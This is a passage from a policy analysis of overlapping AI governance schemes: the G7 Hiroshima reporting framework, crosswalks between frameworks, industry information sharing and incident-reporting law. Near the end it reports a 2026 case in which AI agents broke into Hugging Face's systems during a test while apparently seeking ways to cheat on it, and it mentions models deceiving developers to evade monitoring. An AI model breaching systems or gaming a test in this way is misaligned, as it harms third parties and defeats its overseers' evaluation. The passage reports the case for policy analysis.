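- the OECD AI Principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Council of Europe's AI convention;
- the EU AI Act;
- President Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the UK's AI white paper with its follow-up.

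They read the texts, consulted experts from companies, universities and civil society, and tested their early ideas at an online workshop in August 2024. They sorted the requirements by the stage of a model's life they apply to, from research to use after release. They also separated general statements about transparency from requirements to produce a particular document. Their tables used PAI's own guidance on releasing models as a comparator, which matters when reading their recommendations because they call for the kind of detail that guidance already contained.

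Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflicts, but most of the frameworks contained so little detail that hardly anything in them could conflict. The Hiroshima code, for instance, calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information" but doesn't explain what that means. They expected problems to arise later, as different bodies filled in the details separately.

The EU AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training data, while the Hiroshima code only calls for developers to document their datasets. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, while the code recommends keeping records. The frameworks also differ in which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while the US executive order used a threshold of 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations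 would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul commitments set a computing threshold. Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree early on which models to cover, because there is little point in aligning requirements that apply to different models.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. The Trump administration revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the more detailed EU rules that the authors were waiting for were due that August. Their recommendation that the G7 turn the Hiroshima code into a more detailed framework still makes sense, because so much of the code depends on the word "appropriate".

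### The Stack, the Map, and Anchors and Hooks

PAI later worked with Microsoft on a more general set of tools, *Decoding AI Governance*. They published it as a "zero draft", an early version for comment, and planned a workshop on it ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026. Microsoft takes part in almost every scheme discussed so far, so it has more to gain than most from simpler rules. That interest is no reason to dismiss the tools, but a small rights group may want different things from them.

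The Stack sorts instruments by how abstract they are, with international declarations at the top, legislation in the middle and technical standards at the bottom. The draft Stack in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) had eight layers for 2020 and 15 for 2025. Each layer is a kind of instrument rather than an individual one, so the increase means that new kinds have appeared. The figures also depend on the choice of where to divide one layer from the next.

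The Map arranges the Stack as a grid, with layers as rows and subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability as columns. The subjects come from the OECD AI Principles and the NIST framework. A crowded cell suggests possible duplication and an empty one suggests a gap, but neither is conclusive. For example, two instruments in the same cell may apply to different companies.

Anchors and Hooks describe the connections between instruments on the Map. An anchor is an instrument that gives others a foundation, and a hook builds from an anchor into another layer or subject. PAI and Microsoft used the Hiroshima reporting framework as their example:

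1. On the Stack, it belongs somewhere in the middle. Bogen and colleagues describe it as a link between high-level principles and operational practices.
2. On the Map, it covers several columns, including transparency and risk management.
3. It acts as an anchor for other instruments on identifying and managing risks, which can start from its questions.
4. It acts as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency obligations in the EU AI Act.

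A company could use this to see that its Hiroshima answers might serve as a first draft of some of its EU paperwork. It would still need a crosswalk to find out which answers it could reuse, because Anchors and Hooks show that two instruments are related but don't compare the duties they impose.

### Does mapping reduce duplication?

The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which involves researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, held a dialogue about these tools on 26 April 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that one idea raised there was to map a national framework to the NIST framework, the Hiroshima code and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The map would show firms that complying with one "largely satisfies the others", and so reduce duplication. The published summary gives no example of a firm that has saved work this way.

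The claim is partly right. A map saves companies the time of working out which rules overlap. Some participants thought this work was hardest for smaller organisations and public bodies, which is plausible, since a ten-person start-up can't afford to hire people for it as Microsoft can. Microsoft would learn little from a map, because it had already noticed "significant overlap in core expectations" by the time it filed its 2025 Hiroshima report.

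A crosswalk cannot make one scheme accept work done for another, because the organisation behind the accepting scheme has to agree. Bogen and colleagues write that the designers of the Hiroshima reporting framework intended it to prevent duplicated effort by encouraging alignment with other risk management systems. It may well help companies reuse material, and a third of the first-year reports relied heavily on links to outside sources. But a report doesn't count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer in Europe still has to prepare its technical documentation under the AI Act, however closely the two sets of questions match.

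A company that followed the Hiroshima code in full would meet most of the White House commitments. It would still not have set a threshold for intolerable risk, which is the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments.

Mapping might also prevent duplication by showing sponsors what already exists before they write another pledge. The record so far isn't encouraging, because the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments repeated the White House text even though their drafters knew it.

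Someone deciding whether to fund a crosswalk should therefore ask whether the scheme operators have agreed to use it. A useful crosswalk would have an extra column showing, for each duty, whether the second scheme accepts evidence prepared for the first. Participants at the dialogue wanted to move towards this kind of mutual recognition across borders, which they thought would require shared terms, benchmarks and procedures for checking compliance. They also asked for maps that someone keeps up to date, which costs money every year.

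### Objections and replies from the April 2026 dialogue

Participants in the dialogue spoke on condition of anonymity, so the summary gives their arguments without showing who had an interest in making them. They broadly agreed that having many instruments was not a problem in itself, but they disagreed about what should happen next.

One worry was that harmonising rules could reduce them to the lowest common denominator. For example, if governments merged the three texts compared above by keeping only what all three contain, they would lose the Seoul thresholds, the Hiroshima provisions on copyright and the firm White House promise on bounties. They would keep red-teaming, public reporting and the promise to use AI for the world's greatest challenges, though that promise is unlikely to burden any company.

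The dialogue's answer was to leave room for jurisdictions to set higher standards and share evidence about which approaches work. PAI's 2024 study had suggested agreeing on good practice first and aligning the rules afterwards. That is the right order, but it could take a long time, since the study found no agreement on what good documentation looks like. One speaker also thought that some of the apparent divergence came from countries moving in the same direction at different speeds, which would make harmonisation less urgent. Different speeds may explain why some texts lack details that others have, but not the 2025 change of policy in Washington.

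Another concern was "anchor inflation". If people designate too many instruments as foundations, the label stops helping anyone decide where to start. Partnership on AI makes this more likely by allowing different actors to treat different instruments as anchors, and its main example is an anchor in one role and a hook in another. Participants saw the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal anchor. They also cited the Hiroshima reporting framework as one that was drawing different approaches together. Counting how many later instruments borrow from a text would be a stricter test. The White House commitments would do well on it, even though few people would now choose them as a foundation.

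One participant argued that the word "interoperability" should be reserved for technology and data, where two systems exchange information and can use what they receive. For laws and organisations, the participant preferred the goal of compatibility, which means that different rules can coexist and a company can follow both. Howell and Ifayemi use the word more loosely when they write of "policy interoperability", as do Faveri and colleagues with "regulatory interoperability". Both phrases refer to what this participant would call compatibility or something close to it.

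Technical problems are different from policy choices. If one company's software can't read the label that another company's model attaches to an image, engineers can fix the problem with a common format. Whether developers should have to publish a summary of their training data is a political choice. The EU requires a summary and the Hiroshima code doesn't, but a company can comply with both by publishing one, so the rules are compatible even though they differ. The participant worried that people who confuse technical and policy questions will present a contested policy as a technical necessity, or treat a technical limitation as though it had settled the policy.

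The participants disagreed about what this meant for human rights. One argued that technical standards are strong because they are not political, and that writing rights into them would erode the agreement between countries that they depend on. Others replied that standards developers still have to take account of human rights frameworks, constitutional commitments and international law. The Hiroshima code contains provisions on both technical matters and political values. Under action 7, a label should identify the model that produced the content, and engineers could develop a common format for this. Under action 1, developers should test for threats to democratic values, but governments would have to agree on what counts as a threat before there could be a shared test.

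## Reporting company practices through the Hiroshima framework

A company that belongs to several schemes would save a lot of work if it could describe its practices once and reuse that description for all of them. The Hiroshima reporting framework comes closest to allowing this. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations in 11 countries had published reports under it, and the OECD had rewritten the questionnaire, partly to bring it more in line with other schemes.

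### Filing a report

An organisation can file a report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues listed 13 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, whose governments supported the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not file under these rules. They were unsure about three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) because the EU's own adherence to the Recommendation might make companies there eligible.

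For a reporting officer, the process has five steps:

1. Choose one or more roles on the online form: model developer, application developer or deployer (an organisation that puts AI systems to use).
2. Answer every question. "Not applicable" is often one of the options.
3. Remove anything confidential, get internal approval, and attest that the answers are accurate to the best of the organisation's knowledge.
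4. Submit the report at any time of year. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work.
5. File again within 12 months.

OECD staff do not check whether the questionnaire answers are true, so a false answer with a working link would pass. The OECD can ask for supporting information, which it won't publish, but its rules don't require it to ask. It publishes each report in full. Under a "HAIP Brand", it also lists the names and logos of organisations that commit to the Hiroshima code and complete the questionnaire. The listing is not an endorsement of a company's practices or a certificate that it complies with the code.

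The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if its conduct does not match its report. OECD staff don't examine the substance of reports, so somebody else would presumably have to discover the mismatch, and the rules for filers include no procedure for reporting one. The OECD may also remove an organisation that hasn't filed for over a year. By the end of November 2026, the nine first-year reporters that had not filed again met this condition, though their old reports were still in the OECD's public table.

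Organisations can submit reports at any time, but the reports have been published in batches. CAIDP counted 25 organisations with published reports on 4 May 2026, the same number as at the end of 2025. Then 31 new reports appeared, all dated 2 October. Sixteen of them were for the second quarter, which had ended three months earlier. A company that wants a published report to show a customer may therefore have to wait months for it.

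### From the pilot to the first reports

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. They included developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing, according to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The pilot had participants from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, but no organisation from those countries has published a report since.

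After the pilot, the presidency planned to map existing reporting frameworks to prevent duplication, and to use the results to shorten the text where possible. The finished first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, still had 39 questions, nearly all of them open questions with no length limit. The questions were grouped into seven sections, from risk identification to the public benefits of AI, each labelled with the actions of the Hiroshima code it covered.

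The framework opened on 7 February 2025 with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that 13 companies had promised to take part. All 13 did, although Amazon's report only appeared at the end of October. The OECD had 19 reports by 23 April. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, submitted the twentieth in May, and five more followed between October and December.

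### What the OECD found in the first 20 reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito), published by the OECD in September 2025, analyses the 20 reports available by then. Five more have come out since, bringing the count on the OECD's website to 25. The paper compares the answers under the questionnaire's seven headings and identifies common practices. It calls its results preliminary, and they are based on what organisations wrote about themselves.

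The main findings, summarised in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, were:

- Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks for society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them.
- Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed the same kind of information in contracts.
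- Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but the use of watermarks and similar technical labels was limited, and it was mainly larger firms that were trying them out.
- Organisations commonly worked with governments and academics, and less with civil society.
- Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

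The finding about larger firms needs some caution because a big company has more staff both to carry out evaluations and to write about them, and the analysis can't separate the two. The finding about contracts matters more for anyone who hopes public reports will inform the public, because a supplier can be open with its customers and still publish very little.

*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If the companies are right, some of the practices in a voluntary report are there because a law requires them or soon will. The report is still useful as a description, but it is poor evidence that the Hiroshima code changed what companies do.

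### What version 2.0 changed

The first organisations to report asked for clearer guidance, a simpler format, separate tracks for different roles and closer alignment with other schemes. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI site, also called for questions on AI agents. The OECD tested a new version of the framework with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. Microsoft helped develop the new version through an informal task force, IT Brief Australia reported.

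The OECD (2026) designed the new version of the reporting framework mainly for small and medium-sized enterprises, many of which had found the old one hard to answer. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model often doesn't know how the developer trained it. TELUS Digital had marked several sections "not applicable" because it didn't deploy advanced AI systems.

The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but replaces much of the free text with tick-boxes. It has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but it is longer than it looks because it also has more than 40 lettered follow-ups.

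Icons next to each question show which roles it is for. Deployers can skip nine of the 31 questions, on subjects such as bug bounties and training data, but application developers can skip only one. Small application developers will benefit more from the tick-boxes and from an option in the cybersecurity section to record that a supplier handles the matter under contract.

Other changes affect what a reader can learn:

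- Companies that develop or deploy AI agents now say which controls they use, such as limits on the tools an agent can reach or a way to interrupt it.
- Respondents can name the tools and metrics they use from a catalogue that the OECD maintains, or suggest new ones for it.
- The first version had two questions that mentioned the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The new one has a general question about projects with public benefits.
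- "Harmful bias" is no longer in the wording. Companies describe "fairness" and tick a box for research on "data quality and representativeness".
- An optional question covers the staff time and yearly cost of compliance work. If enough companies answer it, funders will have some real figures on what overlapping schemes cost.

The tick-boxes on copyright show the limits of the format. The form lists them as safeguards for lawful data use, and some are, such as keeping material from piracy sites out of training data. But another box is to "engage in AI training that comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is close to a legal argument AI developers use to defend training on copyrighted work. A company can tick that box without having done anything to protect an author.

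### Pledges and published reports

When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework, it said that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The number that have actually submitted reports is quite different.

| | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that pledged at the first launch | 13 | February 2025 |
| Pledgers from that launch that went on to publish a report | 13 | October 2025 |
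| Organisations that pledged to use version 2.0 | More than 50 | May 2026 |
| Pledgers for version 2.0 with a report published in 2026 | About 20 | 30 November 2026 |
| All reports published in 2026 | 35 | 30 November 2026 |
| All reports since the start | 60 | 30 November 2026 |

The organisations that pledged in May but had not published a report by the end of November include Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. Some may only be late, since Amazon took almost nine months to keep its first pledge. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT filed reports without appearing on the list of pledgers. The number of reports is therefore a better measure than the number of pledges for judging the scheme's success by participation.

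The OECD planned to base its next analysis on reports received by 1 September 2026. That would include at most the 31 reports published on 2 October, since the four published in November came too late. The OECD does not appear to have released the analysis by the start of December, so the only official review is still the one based on the first 20 reports and the old questionnaire. Change will be hard to measure in the next analysis because the 16 organisations that filed in both years probably answered different questions the second time.

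### Can one report serve several regimes?

The report that OpenAI published in April 2025 is a fair test, because OpenAI wrote out most of its answers on risk and security instead of only linking to other documents. Those answers can be compared with what three other regimes need:

- The Seoul commitments require a public safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and an explanation of how outsiders are involved.
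- The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers of the most capable models also have to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each one.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the system through which an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate has to let an outside auditor inspect its processes and records.

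| OpenAI's Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | EU code | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels that trigger safeguards | Reusable in part | Useful as a first draft | Useful as an overview |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | Reusable | Background only | An example for the auditor to check |
| Copyright measures | Not needed | Mostly reusable | Some use, on how the company obtains data |
| Evaluation at each stage of a model's life | Reusable | Useful as a first draft | Useful as an overview |
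| Use of incident reports ("yes") | Not needed | Not reusable | Not reusable |

The Seoul commitments are the easiest match. OpenAI explained that a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. This covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold, but the answer doesn't define the capabilities that count as high or critical or explain how OpenAI chose them, which the Seoul text also requires. Those details are in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its answer on outside testing is more complete. OpenAI described giving more than 100 external testers access to GPT-4o before launch, and named the two government institutes and two private laboratories that had tested its models.

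OpenAI's answers on copyright are the most useful for the EU code. OpenAI wrote that it filters out sites known to host pirated content, respects website owners' instructions not to train on their pages, and blocks outputs that would reproduce protected work. The code covers all three practices, but it also requires a contact point where rights holders can complain, which OpenAI's answer doesn't mention. The answers on safety are less useful because they describe the company's general approach, while the AI Office needs evidence about a particular model, and tests of GPT-4o don't prove that a later model is safe.

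An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 could use the report as an introduction but would then need to see the records behind it. OpenAI described an "enterprise risk framework" that sorts risks by type, likelihood and impact, which is relevant to ISO/IEC 42001. In the same answer it cited ISO 27001, but that standard covers information security, and complying with it doesn't show that a company meets the requirements for managing AI.

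A company can therefore reuse much of the text of its Hiroshima report in other submissions, but the report contains very little of the evidence they require. Better questions would not entirely fix this, because the OECD publishes everything it receives and warns organisations to leave out sensitive information, some of which an AI Office or an auditor needs.

OpenAI's later conduct supports this conclusion. On 28 May 2026, the day the OECD launched version 2.0, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. If OpenAI needed a second document despite the overlap with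 its own safety policy, a Hiroshima report was unlikely to be enough.

Anthropic also saved work by answering most questions in its April 2025 Hiroshima report with a sentence that directs the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a website where it describes how it keeps its voluntary commitments. It only has to update one site, and it can give the same link to every scheme. The report was 10 pages long, while OpenAI's was 30. But readers have to follow the links to learn anything, and they can't be sure that a page still has the text that was there when Anthropic filed.

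Version 2.0 should make reuse somewhat easier. A note to its question on thresholds mentions the Seoul commitments, so a company can write one answer with both in mind. Its copyright tick-boxes include most of the measures in the EU code, along with a contact point for rights holders. A company can also tick boxes to say it follows the EU code and ISO/IEC 42001, though ticking a box for a standard is much less than being certified to it.

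The most practical link is with the newer New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages. The OECD added a question about the statistics and a tick-box about the languages, so these companies can report on both promises in a form that many of them already fill in. Hosts of other summits could ask the OECD for similar additions before designing their own questionnaires.

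### Criticisms and the OECD's responses

Most of the published criticism comes from Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of the first-year reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They work mainly at Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. They disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have filed reports, donate to Brookings, and that one author had since taken a job at Amazon. Several of their recommendations would still make things harder for those companies.

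**Reports are hard to compare.** In the first year, 13 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Many reports didn't make clear whether a practice was in place or only planned, and few gave figures such as error rates. The old questions encouraged this because many only asked companies to confirm that they did something.

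The OECD responded by adding roles and tick-boxes. Readers can now easily find out, for example, which companies say they use independent red-teaming. The boxes don't show how well a company does it, since a firm that hired two testers for a day can tick the same box as one that hired a hundred for several months. The written follow-ups could show the difference, but only if companies put more into them than they did in 2025.

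Some participants don't want the reports compared much. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, then presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, where several people strongly objected to it. According to *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that presented themselves well. The OECD's summary of its own analysis also presents the reports as good-faith contributions that nobody should rank.

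The fear is reasonable because companies can leave the scheme at any time. But some of the objectors' own reports would have been scored, and a careful company gains little from reporting if customers can't tell it apart from a careless one. Structured answers also weaken the objection in practice, because anyone can now count the ticked boxes and publish a ranking without the OECD's help.

Companies have weak incentives to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the first questionnaire filed a report. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large customers could consider reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. So far the OECD has offered recognition through the HAIP Brand and tried to make reporting easier. That may be enough for a small consultancy that wants to be listed alongside Microsoft, but it seems unlikely to persuade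 a large developer that has decided not to take part. A government could reward reporting in its own purchasing without the OECD's permission and see whether more companies file.

**It is unclear who the reports are for.** The researchers behind the Tokyo meeting found that companies were writing for five different audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own staff. They proposed that each report name its intended readers, but Version 2.0 has no question about them. About half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Since the survey went out through professional networks and AI mailing lists, awareness among ordinary business customers is probably much lower.

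Nobody verifies the companies' answers. Bogen and colleagues wanted companies to disclose whether an outsider had audited any part of the report and, if so, who did it and what they found. The new form has boxes for outside testing of AI systems, but none for an audit of the report itself. The OECD has responded to this criticism mostly by stating plainly that it doesn't verify anything, which at least protects readers who see the disclaimer.

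The framework's place among other schemes is unclear. The OECD responded in version 2.0 by mentioning other frameworks in the questions, but its disclaimer still rules out equivalence with any of them. The OECD couldn't change that alone, because only the European Commission can decide what satisfies the AI Act. A more modest step would be for the OECD to publish a table matching its questions to parts of the EU code, so that companies don't each have to work this out themselves.

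**Small organisations struggle to answer the questionnaire.** Bogen and colleagues proposed a separate, lighter version so that the main one could stay demanding. The OECD instead kept a single form and made it easier for everyone, including the large developers that had the staff to answer the harder version.

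## Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

A Hiroshima report describes how a company manages risk over a year. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw needs a faster way to report it, and may have to tell its competitors, a regulator or both. Voluntary initiatives cover only some of these warnings. The law covers others, and some have no channel.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from 12 May, separates three tasks that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which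 is mainly the job of the affected company's engineers, lawyers and security staff.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as the company identifies an incident |
| Direction | Many directions | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
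| Usual basis | Voluntary | Mostly a legal duty | The company's own plans |

Merging these tasks can make each of them worse. If a company had to file a formal report whenever it mentioned a problem to a competitor, it would mention fewer problems. If a reporting rule covered every odd result that engineers find interesting, an agency would have to sort through false alarms to find the serious cases. Companies will also send guesses if a deadline requires them to explain what went wrong before they know. And the agency still needs people who can act on the reports, which a reporting law doesn't provide by itself.

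These are sensible points, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports. The brief assigns most near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) to voluntary channels, where companies choose what to send. It also recommends that companies with a duty to report help define a reportable incident. The Forum presented the same advice at a NIST workshop two days later. Its slides add that the Forum is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

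Aviation, one of the industries the Forum recommends learning from, separates the tasks another way. US pilots can report close calls in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA publishes the accounts with the names removed. People outside the industry can therefore learn about near misses that the mandatory system doesn't cover. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm in their definition of an incident. The first of their seven design dimensions is the policy goal, which seems the right place to start, because an agency that wants early signs of new dangers needs reports of near misses, while one that only wants to punish negligence can mostly do without them.

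### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Forum's six members signed an agreement to share warnings in March 2025, after about a year of work by their technical experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means corrupting what a model learns from.
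- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

The agreement doesn't cover most of what the public would call an AI incident, such as a hiring tool that rejects women or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

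Only member companies receive the information. Before the agreement, the Forum had already arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Members may now use what they receive for nine purposes, including better safeguards, safety tests, threat detection and planning for incidents. If one company warns that its unreleased model is unusually good at chemistry, the others may prepare tests for the same ability but may not use the warning to plan a competing product.

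Restrictions like this matter because the members are competitors. Companies that exchange information about unreleased products can break antitrust law, since the exchange could help them coordinate prices or launch dates. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. Its public descriptions don't cover who would detect misuse or what would happen to the member responsible.

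The Frontier Model Forum published the first results on 16 February 2026, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. According to the May brief, the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

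Outsiders can't check any of this, because neither document contains a count of warnings, a named case or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay before members received them and the share that led to a fix. Companies deciding whether to pay for three years of membership would presumably want those figures, as would governments deciding whether to rely on the channel.

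### Copying by Chinese competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited unnamed people who said the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the companies were trying to detect attempts that broke their terms of service.

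Developers have a safety reason to share this information. A copied model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards, so the original's refusal to help with a cyberattack achieves little if the copy will help. Whoever is making the copy can also spread requests across several developers, so that each sees only part of the pattern. Warnings about suspicious accounts would then work much like warnings about hackers.

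But the three companies also lose money when a cheaper competitor learns from their models, and copying the models breaches their terms whether or not the copier keeps the safeguards. On this view, a few companies are using a safety channel to keep out rivals, and the rivals that worry them are all Chinese. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), lists intellectual property theft and economic losses ahead of potential risks to national security.

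Both motives could lie behind the same exchange, but the reported facts suggest that the channel's scope has widened somewhat. Copying is not listed as one of the three categories. The closest is threats, which covers unauthorised access, but it is debatable whether that includes a paying customer who misuses a model's answers. The Forum's brief in May repeated the original categories and limited their use to safety and security, without mentioning distillation.

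It would help to know whether members would share the same warning about an American start-up and whether they check if the copies lack safeguards. If neither is true, the commercial reading is the better one.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and any that sees the Forum as a defence against Chinese competition has little reason to send it warnings or trust the ones it sends. Moving the work on copying into a separate agreement would make the purpose of each channel clearer and help antitrust authorities judge each on its merits.

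### Legal duties to report

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

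The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
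3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This avoids most of the problems that the Forum later warned about. The law's definition is narrow, the initial report needs only a short description, and the developer can amend it later. But the definition may be too narrow, as an incident in July 2026 showed.

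On 16 July the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on its models had done it during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. The incident was one of the first publicly disclosed cases of its kind, and security had failed at both companies. But California said it didn't meet the threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, so OpenAI had no duty under the state's law to report it.

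OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, and Anthropic and Meta revealed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the other two companies to search their records, or only to publish what they already knew. Either way, OpenAI's disclosure seems to have brought out information that no reporting law had. Hugging Face, the victim, isn't a Forum member, so it was also outside the industry's own warning system.

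In August OpenAI proposed that California extend the law to "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This suggests that not everyone in the industry wants everything to stay voluntary. A company that has already been embarrassed by disclosure has some reason to want its competitors under the same rule. But the proposal is fairly narrow, and might not cover a model that escaped its test environment without reaching anyone's confidential data.

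California's governor went further on 18 November by announcing recommendations for broader incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that the state's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

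The EU AI Act already covers more kinds of harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10 and most other serious harm within 15. The five-day category looks broad enough to include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

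These laws inform governments but do little to warn other developers. California may pass a report to its legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the law has no provision for passing one to a company whose model has the same flaw. Reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, isn't due until 2027. The Forum's agreement therefore complements the law by informing companies that the state doesn't.

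### The OECD's common form and public databases

The OECD has tried to prevent each country from creating its own form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including databases of AI incidents and product recalls. It keeps the ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and adds 19 others considered necessary. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm.

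The OECD's definitions distinguish an incident from a hazard. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's system therefore covers near misses, which California's does not.

The OECD designed its framework to complement national rules, but its mandatory fields do not cover everything California requires. The state requires the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The OECD's mandatory fields cover the description and perhaps some of the reasons. The date is optional, and the form has no direct question about internal use. Either side could fix this with two extra fields, which would be far easier than persuading governments to agree on what counts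 as an incident. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page still describes consistent international reporting as something it is working towards.

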